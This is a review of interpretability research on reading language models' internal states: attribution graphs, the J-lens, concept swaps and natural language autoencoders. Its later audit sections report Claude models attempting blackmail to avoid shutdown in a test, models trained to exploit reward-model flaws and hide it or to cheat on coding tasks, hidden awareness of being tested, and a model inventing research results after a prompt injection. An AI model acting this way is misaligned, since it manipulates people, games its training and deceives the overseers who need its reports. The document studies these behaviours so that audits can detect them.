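| Integrated gradients (averaged between inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

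Integrated gradients did best on average. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching did much worse than the methods that approximate it. On the model with a known circuit, it was worse than random at picking out the right connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow, which led them to run it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Self-repair could cause this mismatch, since removing only one of two interchangeable connections may change nothing.

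In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP outperformed the other attribution methods on this benchmark. But the ranking depends on the measure used. GIM, a method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), is designed to find circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. When Zhang and Wang tested how accurately it estimated individual components' effects, it did worse than plain attribution patching on nearly every task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding circuits, also warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking.

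The MIB comparison didn't include attribution graphs. It did test features from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, and found them no better than neurons for locating a given concept in a model.

### Frozen attention

Attribution graphs show what information moved between positions, but they can't show why the model moved it, because they hold the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the important step, in which an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

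The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph would omit what the S-inhibition heads do through the name movers' queries. The researchers acknowledge that graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

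Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention weights in terms of features and adding this information to the graphs. An attention score depends on a query multiplied by a key, so features contribute to it in pairs. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs. The research group OpenMOSS has also built substitutes with readable attention features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that contributed most to an attention score.

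### A substitute that may compute differently

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output without computing it the same way. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph using a separate transcoder for each layer, and it contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the simpler graph misrepresents how it does so.

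The researchers respond mainly by testing the graph's predictions on the original model. When they ablated features, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. They also made changes in both the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains, including those from an early layer to the final score.

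Some of these tests are also easier to pass than they look. When researchers change a feature that writes to several layers, they hold those layers' activations at the altered values, so the direct effects within those layers necessarily match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

Another reply is to build the graphs from the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, which avoids replacing the MLP layers. Attribution still relies on linear approximations, and neurons may give less complete graphs when only a few units are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neuron and transcoder graphs on 30 prompts by how much of the output they could trace without error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better than neurons, but another did not.

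### Choices in pruning

A graph's completeness depends on how much of it the researcher removes. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt asking for an acronym to four sizes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from the remaining nodes, counting error terms and removed nodes as missing.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
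|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the two Anthropic papers are smaller still, because the researchers chose the parts they found most interesting and grouped features by hand. They published interactive versions of the larger graphs so readers could check these choices. They also finalized the groups before running the experiments that tested them, which makes it harder to fit the groups to the results.

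The graphs normally leave out inactive features, so publishing a larger graph doesn't help with these. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a reader needs to know that these "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two.

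## What the readings show about reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model takes both steps, "spider" should be readable inside the model somewhere between the prompt and the answer, and changing it there should change the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic team that developed the J-lens tested this on three Claude models.

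### Swapping an unstated step

"Spider" appeared in the J-lens readouts at middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the model's state at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the experiment on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

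A swap can fail even when the model did take the step, because the J-lens vector may be a poor match for the direction the model uses. The method also needs a single token for the concept, which all 50 intermediates had. "Tchaikovsky" is more than one token, so the team used the template lens, which has directions for whole words. When they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German.

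The model seems to use the intermediate, such as an animal, before it has computed the answer. The swaps might instead have succeeded because the "spider" vector overlaps with the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then partly swap the numbers too, even if the model never used the animal. In that case, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping 8 for 6 directly. The researchers tried both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers, and swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

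In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda considers another explanation. A model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne without ever identifying France. It could get a general "Frenchness" from champagne, add a direction for capital cities, and arrive at Paris in one step. France and Paris would both contain Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well. Nanda doubts this explanation because swapping the intermediate concept, such as France, worked much better in Claude's middle layers. But on some prompts in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective, so some answers that appear to take two steps may take only one.

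The Anthropic team also represented the intermediates without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split the result into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-step prompts, swapping the J-space part produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the team held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values. Most of the intermediate's effect therefore passes through the small part of the state that the lens can translate into words.

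Similar swaps work in models that take images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 questions in which a model had to recognise a country from its flag, work out the capital, and answer a question about it. Swapping the country inside the model could redirect the final answer, and swapping the capital as well made the result easier to control.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Arithmetic makes the order of the steps easier to check. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readouts at the last token, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent for roughly the first third of the network and then begin to rise together. The first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top about 71% of the way through, 42 follows at about 79%, and 49 leads only in the final layers.

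The researchers checked these depths without the lens. They measured the average difference between the model's states when the first sum was 21 and when it was another number, then added this difference to the state at one layer at a time. This changed the answer at around 71% of depth but had no effect earlier or later. The equivalent change for 42 worked at around 79%, and the one for 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda finds the agreement between the two methods persuasive, but notes that the team sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they appear.

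Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers go on to calculate with these values.

| Swap | Calculation after the swap | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

When 63 was swapped in, the model's answer depended on which value 63 replaced. If the swap simply pushed the model towards a particular output, it should have had the same effect both times.

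### Planning a rhyme

The unstated step can also be a word the model will write later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is the more informative part, because a swap that only made the model more likely to say "light" would not be expected to change the word before it. The planned rhyme must have influenced the model's choice of words leading up to it.

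In another experiment, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It instructed the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and to answer with one letter. Although the prompt named both strategies, the readouts at its end mainly showed the appropriate one, with words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both cases. Nanda sees no good alternative explanation for this result, since there would be little reason for "switch" to be represented at a prompt's final full stop if the model were only predicting the next token.

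### What a reading of the last layers misses

By the last layers, the next token has mostly replaced these intermediate steps. For the arithmetic problem, a reading of the last tenth of Opus 4.5's layers would show 49 but miss the points where 21 and 42 ranked first. The state may still contain traces of both numbers, but changing 21 that late no longer affects the answer, so the model has finished using it.

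When the next token is unrelated to the model's reasoning, the final layers may show no sign of it. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

The same word can play different roles at different depths. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower to imply France. They then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from layers 75–92% of the way through the model made it less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing the vector from layers 38–54% of the way through barely affected naming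 the country, but the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. In these earlier layers, the model evidently uses the concept to rule out an answer. A researcher who looked only at later layers, where the vector mostly promotes the word, would miss this use.

### Which language the intermediate steps are in

When the team asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"). At middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long").

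According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they produce the target language. But a model's training affects which language appears at that stage. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), Trinley, Nakai and colleagues used the logit lens to compare three models on word translation. When the models translated from English to Chinese, the readings from Llama 3.1-8B were mainly English until the final layers, while those from Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a model adapted to Chinese, were mainly Chinese through most of its layers.

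Aya-23-8B, whose training data were more evenly balanced between languages, also showed mainly English, but its middle and late layers showed other languages too, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language. Since English was the source language in this example, some of the English in the readouts could be the word the model was translating. Across all 54 translation tasks, though, the output language affected the readouts more than the input language did.

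Nanda is cautious about concluding that models work in English. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably have much in common and differ mainly in a part that marks the language. Swapping "big" for "long" would then change the shared meaning too, and the Chinese output would change even if the model had never represented the English word. The lens may also be biased towards English words, which could make models seem to rely on English more than they do. Nanda still thinks the results together suggest that English is Claude's default, but expects Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and English.

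Some of the Anthropic team's other findings are consistent with the model sharing meanings across languages and marking the output language separately. In the antonym example, the word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts. The team applied the J-lens to transcoder features too, including one that responds to the concept of water. The lens decodes this feature's input into words from several languages, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The feature then promotes "eau", the French word for water. A feature like this doesn't need the concept to be in English, only a signal that the output should be in French.

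### Removing the readable content

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see how much the model relies on readable concepts in general, the team removed many at once. At each token position, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the state's component along each one. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs to avoid simply deleting the answer. The strongest version of the test covered the widest range of layers.

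Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-step questions correctly, but with the strongest removal its accuracy fell almost to zero. Its scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, hardly changed, and it could still classify the sentiment of a text and find an answer in a passage.

Removal disturbed the model's predictions of most words in ordinary text much less than it disturbed two-step reasoning. The predictions that did change had often depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model produced a fluent but more generic continuation.

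The team also tested GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems. Accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think written steps partly substitute for the J-space. Once the model has written "21", later tokens can attend to it in the text, so the model doesn't have to carry the number internally.

These results show that the model needs this part of its state for two-step questions, but the damage also affected abilities other than reasoning. Performance on translation, trivia and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, and many trivia questions need only one fact. Several of the tasks on which performance held up involve choosing among given options, which may be easier with a damaged state than producing an answer from scratch.

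### Steps that don't appear in order

Other models don't always show the neat sequence seen in the arithmetic example. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to put a saved state's contents into words by inserting the state into a different prompt and letting the model continue. They looked only at questions for which the model got both the whole chain and every separate fact right.

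On two-step questions, the first intermediate became readable before the final answer. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the order reversed. On average, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 at the question's last token, and the first intermediate at layer 5.6 at the subject's last token. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that later layers select among them. An early association could then act as a guess at the answer. The researchers found that such guesses had a stronger effect in the weaker model and on longer chains.

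Patchscopes may exaggerate how early an answer is present, because the model keeps processing the state after the researcher inserts it and could carry out some of the missing steps then. But the finding still shows that success on two-step questions may not carry over to longer chains. It is also compatible with the arithmetic result, since an association may well suggest the last item in a chain of familiar facts but is unlikely to supply the value of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

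Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn-3.5B, a model that seems well suited to them. It passes its state through the same four layers repeatedly before answering, so it can do more computation without writing anything. They used 16 passes for most tests, or 68 layers counting the two at the start and the two at the end.

Researchers compared two decoders, the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which runs the model's last two layers before applying the output step. The results depended heavily on the decoder and the layer. After the fourth layer in the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse" on arithmetic questions, while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".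 Someone who used only the logit lens after the fourth layer, or only the coda lens after the first, could easily conclude that the state held no numbers.

To look for signs of step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues used each decoder at a layer where it worked well. They chose 67 questions, such as 2 × 3 + 1, that the model answered correctly and that had a one-digit intermediate result (6 in this example). If the model worked step by step, the 6 should have risen in the rankings before the 7. Instead, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly during the first few passes, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result overtook the final answer on most questions. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

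This is fairly weak evidence against hidden steps. The only comparison token was "the", so the early rise of both digits could just mean that the model was predicting a number. Huginn also answered only 19% of the full set of such questions correctly, so it may not be able to do much multi-step arithmetic.

Its results on GSM8K suggest that extra passes are a poor substitute for written steps. Going from 4 to 32 passes raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further passes didn't help. With written steps and 64 passes, the model reached 24.9% under the stricter of two scoring methods.

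### Variables and algorithms

Nanda distinguishes the variables in a model's computation, such as the number 21, from its algorithm, the procedure that produces and uses them. The J-lens finds variables, so researchers can learn about the algorithm only indirectly, by reading and changing those variables.

In the arithmetic problem, Sonnet 4.5's readouts show 21, the result of the first step, but not how the model added 4 and 17 to get it. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do this addition with parts of its state that the J-lens can't translate into words.

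The readout "doubled" comes closer to describing a procedure. The Anthropic team built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors, in which both "21" and "doubled" contribute to 42. The model had apparently combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. But in this graph, most of the influence on the answer passes through the unnamed remainder of the state, so the graph explains only part of the calculation.

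Swaps can also show that different procedures use the same variable. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At the original strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the directions the model uses.

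To get closer to the algorithm, the team decoded the inputs and outputs of individual transcoder features. One feature is active when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. Its input side responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Its output side raises the scores of numbers ending in 95 and lowers those of nearby alternatives. A step like this would join the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for "36+59=". The lens helps explain how two pieces of information become an answer here, but only because the researchers applied it to both the input and the output of a component that combines them.

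## When a readable concept is not what the model used

Swapping the unstated word in a two-step question usually changed the answer, so in those cases the model was using what the lens showed. In other tasks, a word can be readable while the model works on its answer but have no effect on that answer. A model can also rely on information that never appears in the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports clear cases of both.

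### Readable but unused

The Anthropic team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language in the text. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. "Spanish" appeared among the top J-lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question.

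| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (one sentence is in French) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task on nearly every trial and had little effect on the other two. Someone with only the readouts couldn't have told these cases apart. The model must get the language of its continuation from something else, probably the passage itself, since the swap didn't change the states at the Spanish words.

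The readout can also contain a word that doesn't describe the text. The team told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readouts. They also built a probe for Python code and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, whereas real Python code changed it a lot. So the instruction put the word into the readout without changing how the model represented the code.

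### Used but unreadable

A model has to track how many characters fit on a line to continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width. Sonnet 4.5 can do this. In one passage, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, although no number appeared among the top three J-lens readouts anywhere in the prompt. A swap that would have turned any number in the forties into the matching number in the sixties did not move the line breaks.

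They then asked the model how long a line was. Numbers now appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. The model answered 46, and with the swap it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the model answered "F", as in "forty-six", and the swap changed this to "S". Numbers appeared at even more positions for this question, though the model never wrote a number. The pattern held across eleven passages.

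The model needed the line width in every case, but only the questions put it in a form the lens could read. Similarly, when the next word of a passage had to be an adjective, the model predicted one without "adjective" or "adj" appearing in the readouts. The label appeared only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. In another test, a real past-tense sentence shifted a tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

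The team calls tasks like line-breaking automatic, by analogy with human skills that need no conscious attention. The label fits these examples, but the team has no way to predict whether a new task will use the J-space. The model may still be using a concept that is missing from the readout.

### How much the readout leaves out

The J-space part of a state is small. At every layer the team measured, it explained at most 10% of the variance in the states beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

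Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the states into features, then checked which features pointed towards a small set of tokens. Excluding features that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15% did. The others included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable that counts down in a programming loop.

But the readout also misses useful content. "Blackmail" isn't a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens can show only "black". For "photosynthesis", it shows "phot". When the unstated step in a question took several tokens to write, the J-lens found it much less often, and swaps failed more often too. The readout doesn't show how its words relate to each other, either. If "leverage" appears while a model reads an email, it could refer to the model's own plan or to something that one character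 might do to another.

The readable part looks much more important when judged by its effects. In the two-step questions, swapping the readable part produced the intended answer more than twice as often as swapping the remainder, even though the remainder is much larger. Most of the remainder's effect came through the readable part.

A small share of a vector can matter a lot if later layers respond strongly to it. In the state (9, 3), the second number supplies a tenth of the squared length, 9 out of 90. If a later component multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 10, the first contributes 9 and the second contributes 30. The team found a similar imbalance in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, where the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. However, they tested each direction separately, and an MLP may respond differently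 when the rest of the state is present.

Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. Removing the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this most clearly changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads. But the model's success rate at reporting a concept that researchers had inserted into its state earlier in the prompt fell from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it.

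These results come from tasks where the model had to name a concept or reason with it. The number swap did not affect line breaks, so no single figure can describe how much of a model's computation the readable part accounts for.

### Concepts a model has been told to avoid

If a model obeys an instruction not to mention a concept, its output won't show whether the concept is still present inside it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) looked for forbidden concepts in the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear may think of it more.

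One experiment gave a model requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. It covered 17 concepts, with probes trained to detect each concept in the model's states. The model named the concept in 48% of replies when told to include it, in 10% when given the request alone, and in none when told not to mention it. The probes still found the forbidden concepts. With states averaged over all tokens, the mean probe score at layer 1 was 0.79 when the model was told not to mention the concept and 0.16 for the request alone.

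Some of this is unsurprising, because the prohibition contains the words "white bear" and the average includes the states at those words. At the last token alone, the largest gap was smaller, 0.67 against 0.39 at layer 3, and it shrank in deeper layers. But the concept was still detectable when the prohibition only described it, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". This also held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. Overall, the scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade it and lowest when it left it out.

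The forbidden concepts may have influenced the replies slightly. Replies written under a prohibition were a little closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain request. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that their evidence is correlational. The model might need the concept to avoid mentioning it, or the concept might merely be present while something else causes the avoidance.

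In Claude, at least, representing a concept can help the model avoid mentioning it, since removing "France" from earlier layers made the model more likely to name France when asked for a different country. But when the Anthropic team told Claude models not to think about something while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the J-lens readouts about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared less often when the team told the models that it was irrelevant to the task. An auditor who finds a dangerous topic in the readouts of a model that is refusing to discuss it may therefore be seeing little more than the effect of the prompt's wording.

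### Readings as evidence in safety audits

Safety auditors would like to know about plans and suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. The J-lens team looked for them in Sonnet 4.5 using a well-known test, in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the assistant down that day. On the emails about the affair, the readouts included "leverage", "black" and "scandal". At the announcement of the shutdown, they included "threat" and "survival". Readouts from early in the prompt had included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

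To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Without the removal, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. With the removal, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test was only one reason it behaved well.

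Nanda has doubts about this experiment. Removing the vector for "test" may only stop the model from writing the word. The rest of its reasoning then can't build on the sentence "this is a test", and its decision may change for that reason alone. Nanda thinks banning the same words from the output might also greatly reduce how often the model mentions a test.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because there was no blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where the model didn't mention a test. At the rate seen after the removal, about 7%, one would expect roughly four cases. This is suggestive, but the number of runs is small.

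The prompt injection case is more useful as an example of finding an explanation. During an audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress. Within the text of the false results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it, and wasn't hiding bad news about its developer as it appeared to be. Nanda, who hadn't thought of this explanation on first reading, found the case impressive. The explanation covers why the model ignored the results, but not why it invented others.

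The team also tested models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens, even for neutral questions like "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained model at the same positions.

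Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was asked for an ordinary function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, its readouts included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. They show that training affected the model, but they aren't evidence that it was deceiving anyone in that reply. Nanda adds that this kind of training tends to make a model dwell on the subject of its training all the time, so hidden goals in ordinary models may be harder to spot.

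Nanda concludes that the J-lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and would like more data on how often it gives false alarms. The J-lens team thinks it could flag transcripts for people to review, but doesn't claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. If a model has practised a form of misbehaviour enough, it might do it as automatically as it breaks lines, without the plan appearing there.

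### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single tokens leaves the reader to work out how the words fit together. In May 2026, another Anthropic team published a method that describes a state in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first receives an internal state in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the state. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original:

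variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the states)

Always guessing the average state would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6–0.8. This is a much larger share of the state than the J-space covers, but the two figures measure different things, because the second model can use patterns of language learned in training to fill in what the description leaves out.

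This training does not reward descriptions for being true, and some are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The researchers found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several token positions were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare a claim against.

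The researchers faced this problem when they used the method to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, while a description of its state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check whether such descriptions reflect anything real, the researchers varied how test-like the situation was. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, rewrote evaluation prompts to look more realistic, and pushed the model's state towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The descriptions generally changed as expected in all three cases.

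On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. These percentages depend on the counting method, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. On the blackmail evaluation, this method found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning.

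The J-lens gives a measure that takes less compute. It is the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readouts, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. At the starts of Opus 4.6's turns, the measure scored 0.85 at separating positions that the autoencoder method had flagged from unflagged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure on all eleven evaluations tested, clearly on eight. The measure can be wrong if a conversation is about fiction.

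AI agents can also use both methods in audits. In one comparison, an agent had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts, but much worse on the other two. In one, the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the agent scored 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder. In the other, the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model answered 42. The agent scored 4.5 with the J-lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the researchers took the correct answers from a study that had used it.

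Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task, in which an agent had to discover why a model was misbehaving. The model was a version of the one trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Agents that couldn't see the model's training data could find the cause with the autoencoder, but not reliably with sparse autoencoders. But the result depended on the layer. The output of an autoencoder trained on states from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained on states from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, such as those the training had encouraged.

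### Four checks for a claim about what a model used

To show that a model used a concept, researchers need a baseline, a random control, an intervention and a second method.

The baseline is the same reading on prompts or models where the concept should be absent. Without one, a reader can easily mistake a word that the lens ranks highly everywhere for a finding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of test awareness to 50 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. They therefore treated a rate of about 4% as background noise.

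Any large enough change to the model's state can alter its answer, so a random control makes an equally large change in an unrelated direction. In the odd-number example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the model's state so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They converted the edit into a change to the state, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after random changes. This result also avoids Nanda's objection, because the edit concerned rewards and penalties, while the outcome was whether the number was odd or even.

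An intervention is more convincing if researchers also try it on a model that shouldn't depend on the concept. The J-lens team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. The training also made it more honest when nobody interrupted. On a test that asked it to report on a software bug that an agent had faked, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so the removal doesn't make every model less honest. If an intervention has no effect, the concept may still have mattered, because self-repair can hide the loss.

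The second method should depend on different assumptions from the first. Nanda gives only limited weight to agreement between the J-lens and natural language autoencoders, because both may rely on how the model represents words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had stronger support in the case of the Russian reply. Their descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 already represented the user's first language as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. They therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.
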